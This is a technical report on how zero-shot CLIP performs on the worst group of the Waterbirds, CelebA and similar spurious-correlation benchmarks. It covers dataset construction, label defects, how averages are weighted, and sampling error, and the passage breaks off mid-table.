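# Worst-group accuracy of zero-shot CLIP on background and attribute correlation benchmarks

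## CLIP, zero-shot classification and worst-group accuracy

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model that measures how well a short text fits an image. It can classify images without any training on the task. To separate waterbirds from landbirds, a user compares each photograph with "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and keeps the better match. This method classifies most photographs correctly, but it often labels a gull in front of a bamboo forest as a landbird, apparently because both the forest and the gull affect the match.

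*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports how background affected the accuracy of one retrained copy of CLIP on Waterbirds, a collection of bird cut-outs on land or water backgrounds. The model had three classes to choose from. It correctly classified 80.2% of waterbirds over water and 48.1% over land, though some of the errors may have gone to the third class. For landbirds, it was correct on 71.7% over land and 38.8% over water. OpenAI's own CLIP showed similar trends. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set would hide these differences, so worst-group accuracy measures only the kind of image where the classifier does worst.

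### How CLIP learns to match images and texts

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They gathered the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each.

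Training goes batch by batch. Each batch holds N image-text pairs (N was 32,768). The encoders embed everything, each embedding gets rescaled to length 1, and the next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every image with every text. For vectors of length 1 this is simply their dot product. Of the N × N similarities, N belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches, and training raises the first kind at the expense of the others. With uᵢ for the embedding of image i and vⱼ for the embedding of text j, the image-to-text half of the loss is

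L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) )

The text-to-image half of the loss swaps u and v, and the full loss is the mean of the two halves. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss, and CLIP learns it along with its other parameters.

Radford and colleagues point out that each batch amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes, where each class has one example and a text instead of a label. CLIP is therefore trained throughout to classify images by description. However, the loss does not require it to use the bird to match an image with its text. If texts about gulls mostly accompany pictures of the sea, CLIP can also use the sea to find the right text (see the section on pretraining).

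A CLIP model's image encoder is called its backbone. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into square patches and process them together. Studies of worst-group accuracy mostly use ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. In the ViT names, B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

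Two related models often appear beside them:

- ALIGN, from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, applies the same kind of loss to 1.8 billion lightly filtered pairs of images and web alt-texts.
- AltCLIP, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AltCLIP*, is OpenAI's CLIP with a multilingual text encoder in place of the original one.

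### The prompts are the classifier

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching that CLIP learned in training. The classifier inserts each class name into a prompt template, such as "a photo of a ...", and embeds the resulting prompts and the image. It rescales all the embeddings to length 1, computes the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt, and assigns the image to the class with the highest similarity. CLIP also divides the similarities by the temperature and converts them into probabilities, but neither step changes which class comes first.

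This procedure is a linear classifier. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) writes it as a matrix whose columns are the text embeddings, multiplied by the image embedding. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, compare the formula with that of an ordinary linear classifier. The only difference is that an ordinary classifier learns the columns from labelled examples, while here the text encoder produces them from the prompts.

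With two classes the rule becomes simpler still. Let t₁ be the embedding of the waterbird prompt, t₀ that of the landbird prompt, and u that of the image, all of length 1. The classifier answers "waterbird" when u·t₁ > u·t₀, which is the same as

u·w > 0, where w = t₁ − t₀

For a given image, the predicted class depends only on w, the difference between the two text embeddings. Replacing "waterbird" with "seabird" changes w and so can change any prediction, even though the model and images stay the same. On most of their datasets, Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of several templates for each class, which still gives one vector per class and therefore one w.

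A toy calculation shows how the gull in the forest goes wrong. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, worked it through for a landbird over water; here it is with the roles swapped. Suppose embeddings have two perpendicular directions of length 1. Direction b stands for the bird, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. Direction s stands for the scenery, positive for water and negative for land. The invented values are:

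- waterbird prompt: 0.6b + 0.4s
- landbird prompt: −0.6b − 0.4s
- photograph of a waterbird on land: 0.3b − 0.7s

The photograph's dot product is 0.18 − 0.28 = −0.10 with the waterbird prompt and +0.10 with the landbird prompt, so the classifier predicts "landbird". In the linear form, w = 1.2b + 0.8s, which puts more weight on the bird than on the scenery. The classifier still gets this photograph wrong because the scenery makes up more of its embedding than the bird does. The same bird over water would score 0.36 + 0.56 = 0.92 and be classified correctly.

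Adila and colleagues stress that the error occurs only when scenery is present in both the prompts' embeddings and the image's. Removing it from the prompts' side, w, gives the gull a score of +0.36, which is the correct answer. With w unchanged, reducing the scenery in the image's embedding from 0.7 to anything below 0.45 also corrects the answer.

CLIP's rule has no bias term, the adjustable constant that lets an ordinary classifier shift its cut-off, so the cut-off is always zero. Unlike in the toy case, real image embeddings need not fall evenly on either side of it. If most lie on the landbird side, the classifier tends to predict "landbird" on every background. This tendency, called a threshold offset, can lower accuracy on waterbirds over land even if the forest background has no effect.

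### Groups and the accuracy of the worst one

A spurious attribute is a feature that often accompanies a class but does not define it, such as a water background for waterbirds. A group is the set of all test images that share one class y and one value a of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, also has four: the classes are blond and dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. If Acc(g) is the share of images in group g that the classifier gets right, then

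worst-group accuracy = min over g of Acc(g)

average accuracy = Σ p(g) · Acc(g), summed over all groups g

gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

The weights p(g) are the groups' shares of either the test set or the training set. This choice can change the average considerably but does not affect worst-group accuracy. For the retrained CLIP in the opening example, the worst group is landbirds over water, with 38.8% accuracy. The worst group can thus differ from the one a reader expects, and it can vary between classifiers.

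The metric in this form goes back to Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who also assembled Waterbirds. They define the risk of a classifier θ as its expected loss in the group where that loss is highest:

R(θ) = max over g of E[loss(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, worst-group accuracy is 1 − R(θ). The maximum in R(θ) is useful because it makes worst-group accuracy a lower bound, sampling error aside, on accuracy for any test set that mixes the same groups in other proportions. Accuracy on such a test set is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when the test set contains only that group. The bound does not apply to backgrounds that the groups do not contain, such as a city street.

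Average accuracy sets no lower bound on accuracy within each group. When group weights are very unequal, it can stay high even if a classifier gets every image in one group wrong. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. If groups are weighted by their share of the training set, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose 1.2 points of average accuracy.

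### From trained classifiers to CLIP

Sagawa and colleagues designed worst-group accuracy for classifiers that learn from the benchmark's own training set. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. A likely explanation is that 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set have water behind them, so the background is an easy and usually correct clue. Sagawa and colleagues then trained directly to reduce the worst group's loss, with a strong penalty on large weights, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

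CLIP's zero-shot classifier doesn't use a benchmark's training images, and it was considered robust to test images that differ from those in the usual benchmarks. Most evaluations of such models reported only average accuracy, so it was unclear whether this robustness extended to individual groups. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) tested this with 11 large pretrained models on nine benchmarks. On Waterbirds, CLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, a gap of 55.6 points. On CelebA, the figures were 81.9% and 74.0%, a gap of 7.9 points.

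Zhang and Ré also trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings of the Waterbirds training set. Its average accuracy was higher than the zero-shot classifier's, at 93.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was lower, at 7.9%. Both classifiers are linear and use the same image embeddings, so they differ only in their weights. Learning those weights from the skewed training set therefore lowers worst-group accuracy. But the zero-shot classifier, whose weights come from the prompts alone, already has a gap of more than 50 points between average and worst-group accuracy.

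Any link between waterbirds and water in the zero-shot classifier must come from pretraining or from the prompts. The two are hard to separate completely, because the user chooses the words but pretraining determines the vector they produce. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured 92.0% average and 59.4% worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Because classifiers trained on the benchmark show similar drops, they inferred that the pretraining data contain similar spurious correlations. The inference is plausible, but the similarity is weak evidence for it, because the size of CLIP's drop depends heavily on which study's measurement is used. Adila and colleagues found a gap between average and worst-group accuracy almost twice as large for the same backbone.

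Disagreements of this size are common. *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which both propose ways to raise worst-group accuracy, each report plain zero-shot results as a baseline. Here they are beside the others, all for Waterbirds and in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Backbone | Source | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 92.2 | 36.6 | 55.6 |
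| ResNet-50 | *PerceptionCLIP* | 90.5 | 16.1 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-50 | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 92.4 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | Adila and colleagues | 88.7 | 27.3 | 61.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | *PerceptionCLIP* | 90.6 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | Setlur and colleagues | 92.0 | 59.4 | 32.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 88.2 | 26.5 | 61.7 |

The averages stay within about four points of each other, but the worst-group figures for a single backbone differ by more than 30. The ranking of the backbones also reverses. ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy is 28.5 points higher than ResNet-50's in *PerceptionCLIP* and 27.7 points lower in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*. Both papers describe prompts of the form "a photo of a waterbird", so the general style of the template cannot explain the reversal. It could come from small differences in wording or punctuation, since the prompts determine w, from different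 pretrained weights under the same backbone name, or from different preparation of the images. The disagreement is wider on CelebA, where Adila and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 74.3% for ViT-L/14 and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports 27.0%.

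## The Waterbirds and CelebA test sets

Zero-shot CLIP can score lower on Waterbirds or CelebA because of its pretraining, the prompts, or defects in the test set. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how each test set was made.

### How Waterbirds was made

The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of photographs of 200 species with a pixel-level outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues cut out the birds along these outlines and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

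A bird counts as a waterbird if it is a seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or is listed as "waterfowl" (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird.

In the training split, 95% of the birds in each class have the expected background and 5% have the other. In the test split, half of each class is on land and half over water. Because each bird's background comes from a different photo, the waterbirds on land should have a similar mix of species, poses and photographic quality to the waterbirds over water. If CLIP classifies far fewer waterbirds correctly on land than over water, the background is the obvious cause. This is close to a randomised experiment, which is the best reason to use the set.

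However, the comparison only works within a class. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on land also differ in the type of bird, and an offset in the classification threshold would raise accuracy on one group and lower it on the other.

The outlines also let a researcher hide or replace the background and test a model on the same bird again. Waterbirds is still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes it among its datasets, and also includes a prompt that instructs Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to ignore the background.

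### How the CelebA task was made

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for features such as smiling or blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues used the blond hair label as the class and the "Male" label as the spurious attribute, and kept CelebA's official split into training, validation and test images. The two labels were already correlated in CelebA. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94% of the images with the blond label show women.

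The CelebA images are ordinary photographs, which is an advantage over Waterbirds, but nobody can assign gender at random. Blond men may differ from blond women in the length, shade and styling of their hair, and all of these affect how easy it is to see that the hair is blond. If CLIP does worse on blond men, it may be relying on gender, or their hair may be harder to classify.

Gender is also a complicated visual feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a classifier would have to infer it from several simpler features, including beards, hairstyles, make-up and chin shape. They expected classifiers trained on CelebA to exploit it less than the simpler spurious features in their other datasets. The much smaller zero-shot gap that Zhang and Ré found on CelebA is consistent with this expectation,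 but it is only suggestive because the two tasks differ in so many other ways.

### Group sizes

| Set | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds over water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds over water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | All | 4,795 | 5,794 |
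| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |
| CelebA | All | 162,770 | 19,962 |

Sagawa and colleagues give the training totals and the smallest training group of each set. Zhang and Ré add the 1,057 waterbirds over water and the 22,880 blond women. The other counts are those commonly used for the released splits. In the training columns, the counts add up to the published totals, and the landbird counts match the 95% rule.

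Published accuracies offer a partial check on the test counts. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report zero-shot worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 31.93% for ViT-L/14 and 35.36% for ResNet-50. These match 205 and 227 correct answers out of 642, so the worst group for both models was probably one of the two waterbird groups. Their figure for ViT-B/32, 41.37%, is impossible with 642 images but matches 933 correct answers out of 2,255, which suggests that its worst group was a landbird group.

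The same arithmetic shows, less expectedly, that blond men were not ResNet-50's worst group on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 69.69%, which is impossible for the 180 blond men in the test set, since 125 correct answers make 69.44% and 126 make 70.00%. Blond men are the rarest group in the training data, but they need not be the hardest group for a classifier that never used those data.

The test proportions of Waterbirds differ from its training proportions because Sagawa and colleagues wanted enough images to measure the rare groups. If only 5% of the waterbirds had been on land, as in training, the test set would have had about 64 such images instead of 642. They could make more only because they generated the images themselves. The test set still has about 3.5 landbirds for each waterbird because CUB has more landbirds. The validation split, which researchers use to choose settings,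 has the same balance of backgrounds as the test split. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this balance is unusual in practice and makes it easier to choose settings for the worst group.

The CelebA test split keeps roughly the natural proportions because there was no way to create more images of blond men. Blond men are 5.7% of the blond people in the training split and 6.8% in the test split. The test split has only 180 of them, so a single image changes accuracy on this group by more than half a percentage point, and sampling error is correspondingly large (see the next section).

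The Waterbirds test set does not have the skew of the training data, so Sagawa and colleagues compute its average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training data.

### Defects of Waterbirds

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. It also describes a corrected version, CUB++, which leaves out 119 images whose true species is not among CUB's 200. Most of these errors probably do little harm in Waterbirds, because a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull is still a waterbird.

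Putting a whole species in the wrong class would do more damage. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists a land or water label for each CUB species, and the label for the Eastern Towhee, a bird of thickets and woodland edges, is "water". Towhees are not on Sagawa and colleagues' list of waterbirds. The label probably came from a text search for "tern", which also matches "Eastern". If so, the search would also have matched two other landbirds in CUB, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee.

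The test split has about 29 images per species, so three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds would make up about 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score about 93% on waterbirds and 100% on landbirds. A weaker classifier would lose less accuracy, since it would have misjudged some of those birds anyway. An error of this size cannot explain worst-group accuracies of 30% or 40%, but it matters when comparing two methods that both score around 90%.

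Even the correct labels follow a convention that zero-shot CLIP is not given. Kingfishers and the Red-winged Blackbird live beside water but count as landbirds because they are not on the list of waterbirds. A trained classifier can learn this convention from examples, but a zero-shot classifier has only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", and some of its errors are reasonable readings of those words.

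The backgrounds cause a different kind of label error, because some of the Places photographs already contain birds. If a warbler is pasted onto a photograph of a lake with ducks, "a photo of a waterbird" correctly describes the image, but the benchmark counts that answer as a mistake. Such errors would lower accuracy on landbirds over water even if the water itself had no effect.

Finally, the composites do not look like photographs. A songbird can hang over the open ocean with its feet curled around a missing branch, in light that does not match the scene. CLIP learned from images on the web, few of which look like this. Comparing backgrounds within a class probably does not cancel out the effect of this oddity, because a gull over the sea looks much more natural than a perching warbler does there. The drop on Waterbirds may therefore be larger than the drop on real photographs would be,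 which is one reason for tests on natural images such as CounterAnimal (see the section on pretraining). The range of scenes is also narrow, since the "land" backgrounds show only two kinds of forest.

### A version without birds in the backgrounds

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, addressed one of these defects by regenerating Waterbirds with the original recipe but discarding background photographs that contained birds. They do not say how many photographs they discarded, and they describe no correction to the species labels, so the towhees may well still be among the waterbirds.

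They needed the set for an experiment in which they removed parts of the image encoder (see the section on causes of error). Their results before the removal show how CLIP does on the cleaned images. For an openly trained CLIP with a ViT-B/16 backbone, the group accuracies were:

| Class | Expected background | Other background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.0% | 50.7% | 41.3 points |
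| Landbirds | 94.8% | 53.4% | 41.4 points |

Stray birds in the backgrounds therefore cannot be the main cause of the failure, at least for this model. How much they contribute on the original set is unknown, because Balasubramanian and colleagues did not report the same model's results on both versions. A threshold offset would not explain the nearly equal drops in the two classes on the unusual background, because it would help one class and hurt the other.

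DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, reached at least 96.7% accuracy in all four groups of the cleaned images, which shows that the pasted birds remain recognisable on both backgrounds. Its score is not fairly comparable with that of zero-shot CLIP, because DINOv2 has no text encoder and needs another way to assign the classes.

For new work on CLIP, a version of Waterbirds with clean backgrounds and corrected species labels would be better than the original. Results on that version would not be directly comparable with published ones, so a careful study would report results on both.

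### Defects of CelebA

CelebA labels hair as either blond or not, but hair colour varies continuously, so the line between light brown and blond depends on the annotator, the lighting and the photograph. Delzer and Bender note that the dataset's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Ten doubtful labels would matter little in a large group, but among the 180 blond men they could change the accuracy by more than five points.

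Gender is likewise a single yes-or-no label, "Male", and everyone without it counts as female. The label records how a person looks in a photograph, not how they identify, and has no option for people who fit neither category. Appearance is the right thing to record when testing only whether a person's apparent gender affects CLIP's answer, but the label also correlates with other visible features, such as make-up.

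In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to perform well on its worst group, but defined the groups by "Wearing Lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training. Lipstick is evidently a good stand-in for gender in these photographs, so a difference between the "male" and "female" groups could be partly a difference between faces with and without make-up.

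The wording of the CelebA classes is a further problem, particularly for zero-shot classifiers. The label separates blond hair from everything else, and *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as "non-blond or blond". Sagawa and colleagues called the non-blond class "dark", which made no difference to classifiers that learn from numbered labels. But CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text prompts, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" and "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair".

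Neither prompt describes a bald or white-haired man. If "blonde hair" is the closer match for his photo, the benchmark records an error in the non-blond male group. Grey-haired and bald celebrities are mostly men, so the wording of the prompts could produce an accuracy gap between men and women even if CLIP did not link gender with blondness. This might also help explain why blond men are not always the worst group on CelebA.

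### Other sets in the same papers

Papers that test on Waterbirds and CelebA often add one or more of the following.

| Set | Task | What defines a group | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | Pneumonia or no pneumonia | Diagnosis and the patient's gender | To try a method on a medical version of CLIP |
| ISIC | Benign or malignant skin lesion | Diagnosis and a coloured patch beside the lesion | To test reliance on an object with no medical meaning |
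| FMoW | 62 types of building or land use in satellite images | World region | To test many classes at once, or differences between regions |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | Object and style (photo, painting, cartoon or sketch) | To test changes of visual style |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | Object and source collection | To test differences between photograph collections |
| Living-17 | 17 kinds of animal | Subclass, such as gibbons among the apes | To test whether a class name covers all its members |

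The groups in the COVID-19 set appear to be very small. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested BiomedCLIP, a CLIP variant for biomedical images, and found 61.81% average and 44.83% worst-group accuracy. The worst-group figure matches 13 correct answers out of 29, and if the group is that small, a single X-ray changes its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The set can show that a method runs on medical images, but it is a poor basis for ranking methods.

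ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion photographs, has an unusually clear spurious attribute. Some photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and these patches appear almost only beside benign lesions. The dataset may therefore contain no malignant lesions with patches, so a study should state which groups its worst-group accuracy covers.

Unlike groups as usually defined, each of FMoW's five groups contains all the images from one region (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania), whatever their class. A region can therefore score badly because it has more images of difficult classes, even if CLIP recognises each class equally well everywhere. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured 26.02% average and 18.06% worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14. With an average that low, the main difficulty is distinguishing 62 classes in overhead images, and differences between regions are secondary.

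In PACS and VLCS, the kind of picture varies. Ye and colleagues found that ViT-L/14 averaged 98.1% on PACS and 79.8% in its worst group. On VLCS, the average was 72.4% and the worst group only 4.1%. A spurious attribute may not explain all of the gap on VLCS, which combines four older collections whose makers chose and labelled their images differently. A photograph of a person on a chair could also reasonably be labelled as either "person" or "chair".

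Living-17 has no spurious attribute. Zhang and Ré include it as an example of groups that are subclasses, and its training groups are nearly equal in size, from 1,009 to 1,076 images. Of the four sets in their main comparison, it still produced the largest gap for ResNet-50, with 86.7% average and 6.0% worst-group accuracy. This is possibly because a broad class name matches some of its members much better than others. A prompt about apes, for example, might match gorillas well but gibbons poorly. Removing background information from the embeddings is unlikely to help on this set.

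## Computing and checking worst-group accuracy

Measuring a zero-shot classifier's worst-group accuracy requires a test set with class and attribute labels, but no training. Papers often omit details that readers need, such as which group had the lowest accuracy or how the average was weighted. Readers can calculate some of these details from the published figures.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model and the preprocessing. A backbone name is not enough, because different sets of pretrained weights share names such as ViT-B/32. Lu and colleagues took theirs from OpenCLIP, an open-source library that offers OpenAI's weights alongside weights from other groups. Image size matters too: OpenAI released ViT-L/14 in a 224-pixel and a 336-pixel version.

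2. Fix the prompts before seeing any test results. Choosing the wording that scores best on the test images would fit the classifier to those images. Zhang and Ré tried several templates for each dataset and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation split. That keeps the test set clean, but it uses class and group labels for the validation images, so a paper should say so.

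3. Embed every test image and every prompt. It is worth saving the image embeddings, since a later test of other prompts can reuse them.

4. Classify every image by cosine similarity, without adjusting the cut-off.

5. Count the images and the correct answers in every group. On Waterbirds the group sizes should come out at 2,255, 2,255, 642 and 642. If accuracy is far below 50% in all four groups, the prompts and the class labels are probably in opposite orders.

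6. Report the accuracy and size of every group, the name of the worst one, the average and its weights, the exact prompts and the source of the model weights.

### Four group accuracies and three averages

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* gives all four group accuracies on Waterbirds for OpenAI's CLIP and for CLIPpy, the paper's own model. CLIPpy changes how the image encoder combines information from different parts of the picture to preserve the locations of objects.

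| Group | Share of test set | Share of training set | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIPpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 38.9% | 73.0% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds over water | 38.9% | 3.8% | 90.5% | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 11.1% | 1.2% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds over water | 11.1% | 22.0% | 88.3% | 76.9% |

For OpenAI's CLIP the worst group is waterbirds on land, at 70.1%. The average depends on the weights:

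- test-set weights: 0.389 × 99.1 + 0.389 × 90.5 + 0.111 × 70.1 + 0.111 × 88.3 ≈ 91.3%
- training-set weights: 0.730 × 99.1 + 0.038 × 90.5 + 0.012 × 70.1 + 0.220 × 88.3 ≈ 96.1%
- equal weights: (99.1 + 90.5 + 70.1 + 88.3) / 4 = 87.0%

The gap for the same predictions is therefore 21.2, 26.0 or 16.9 points, depending on the weights. Training-set weights give the highest average because 95% of the training images show a bird on its expected background, where CLIP does best. Test-set weights give the share of test images classified correctly, training-set weights allow comparison with Sagawa and colleagues' results, and equal weights stop the large landbird groups from dominating the average. If a paper reports all four group accuracies, readers can compute any of these averages.

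The gap is a poor measure on its own, because a classifier that guessed at random would have almost no gap. With test-set weights, CLIPpy averages 80.7%, so its gap is only 5.8 points. The paper focuses on a related quantity, the drop in accuracy within each class when the background changes. For OpenAI's CLIP the drops are 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds, and for CLIPpy they are 2.0 and 4.1. CLIPpy clearly depends less on the background, but OpenAI's CLIP is more accurate in three of the four groups, by 10 to 15 points. CLIPpy is more accurate only on waterbirds on land, by 4.8 points.

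These accuracies are not directly comparable with those from the usual pair of prompts, because the paper uses a non-standard scoring rule. The rule replaces "waterbird" and "landbird" with species names such as "Laysan Albatross" and adds a third category, "background". It compares these texts with separate positions in the image and ignores positions where "background" is the best match. The paper also reports that results vary substantially with the choice of prompts. The scoring rule and prompts may explain why 70.1% is well above the other worst-group figures for OpenAI's models in this report, none of which exceeds 60% on Waterbirds.

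### Sampling error

The test images are a sample of all the images that the same recipe could have produced, and another sample would have given slightly different accuracies. For a group of n images with accuracy p, written as a fraction, the usual 95% margin is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either landbird group, Waterbirds | 2,255 | 40% | 2.0 points |
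| Either waterbird group, Waterbirds | 642 | 40% | 3.8 points |
| Blond women, CelebA | 2,480 | 75% | 1.7 points |
| Blond men, CelebA | 180 | 75% | 6.3 points |
| Probable worst group, COVID-19 X-rays | 29 | 45% | 18 points |

Average accuracy over all 5,794 Waterbirds test images has much less sampling error than worst-group accuracy. At 91%, its margin of error is about 0.7 points, so nearly all the sampling error in the gap between the two comes from the worst group.

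The drops within a class are larger than this uncertainty. For OpenAI's CLIP in the example above, accuracy drops by 18.2 points on waterbirds, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, and by 8.6 points on landbirds, with a margin of 1.3. CLIPpy's lead of 4.8 points on waterbirds on land is much less certain, since two separate samples of 642 images would give a margin of error of about 4.9 points.

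Papers on zero-shot classification rarely report these margins. Lu and colleagues correctly describe their results as deterministic, because the same model, prompts and images always produce the same answers. Zhang and Ré report "± 0.0" beside their zero-shot accuracies because their error bars measure variation between random seeds, and zero-shot classification has no random step. In both cases, the accuracy could still differ on new images.

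Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. Suppose two groups of 180 images both have a true accuracy of 75%. One will usually score a little higher than the other by chance. Worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two scores, which averages about 73.2%, nearly two points too low. The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger. On Waterbirds it hardly matters when one group is far behind the others, but it can be considerable on a dataset with dozens of small groups.

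Comparing two classifiers on the same images requires a different calculation, because only the images that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. If a new prompt corrects the predictions for 10 of the 180 blond men and makes 4 others wrong, accuracy rises by 6 images, or 3.3 points. The margin of error is about 4.0 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. This calculation requires the individual predictions, which is a good reason to publish them.

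These margins do not account for wrong labels, different prompts or different pretrained weights. Differences of 30 points between papers that use the same backbone and test set are far too large to be sampling error. The section on class names and prompt templates discusses their causes.

### A ceiling on the average

A low accuracy in one group limits how high the average can be. Even if the classifier is perfect everywhere else, it loses that group's errors, so

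average ≤ 100 − p(g) × (100 − Acc(g))

where p(g) is the group's share as a fraction and accuracies are in per cent. If a waterbird group has an accuracy of 40%, for example, it costs at least 0.111 × 60 = 6.6 points with test-set weights, and the average cannot exceed 93.4%. With training-set weights the same accuracy on waterbirds on land costs only 0.7 points.

If an average is above its ceiling, an assumption about the weights or the worst group is wrong. We can test this method on Sagawa and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50, because they state that they use training-set weights. The model had 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. With test-set weights, the average could be at most 95.6%, even if the worst group were one of the two smaller ones, so the published figures alone would have ruled out those weights.

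The same calculation rules out test-set weights for the linear classifier that Zhang and Ré trained on CLIP's ResNet-50 embeddings. They reported 93.5% average and 7.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but with test-set weights the average could be at most 89.8%. They most likely used training-set weights, presumably also for the zero-shot row of the same table.

That narrows down the worst group of their zero-shot ResNet-50, which had 92.2% average and 36.6% worst-group accuracy. With training-set weights, the average could be at most 53.7% if accuracy on landbirds on land were 36.6%, and at most 86.0% if accuracy on waterbirds on water were 36.6%. Both limits are below 92.2%, so the worst group must be one of the two with an unusual background.

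Weighting probably also explains part of a disagreement between papers. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 35.36%, within sampling error of Zhang and Ré's, but an average of 80.64%, almost 12 points lower than theirs. Lu and colleagues' averages look like test-set averages, since 20 of the 24 in their Waterbirds table correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 5,794, and only about 14 would by chance. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 45.3 points in Lu and colleagues' results and 55.6 in Zhang and Ré's, but much of that difference could come from the weights rather than from the classifiers' robustness.

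### Whole numbers of images

A group's accuracy must be a whole number of correct answers divided by the group's size. In a group of 642 images, the possible accuracies are about 0.16 points apart, and none rounds to 41.37%. This suggests that ViT-B/32's 41.37% on Waterbirds comes from a landbird group.

A mismatch rules a group out if the paper used the standard split and did not average several runs or prompts. A match is weaker evidence because it can happen by chance. For a figure with two decimals, the chance is roughly the group's size divided by 10,000, which gives 2% for 180 images, 6% for 642, 23% for 2,255 and 98% for the 9,767 non-blond women in CelebA. With one decimal, the chances are ten times higher, so the check rules out few groups on Waterbirds.

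The table below shows the check for all six zero-shot results that Lu and colleagues report on the two sets. The last column lists every group size that could have produced the worst-group accuracy, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Set | Backbone | Average | Worst group | Group sizes that fit |
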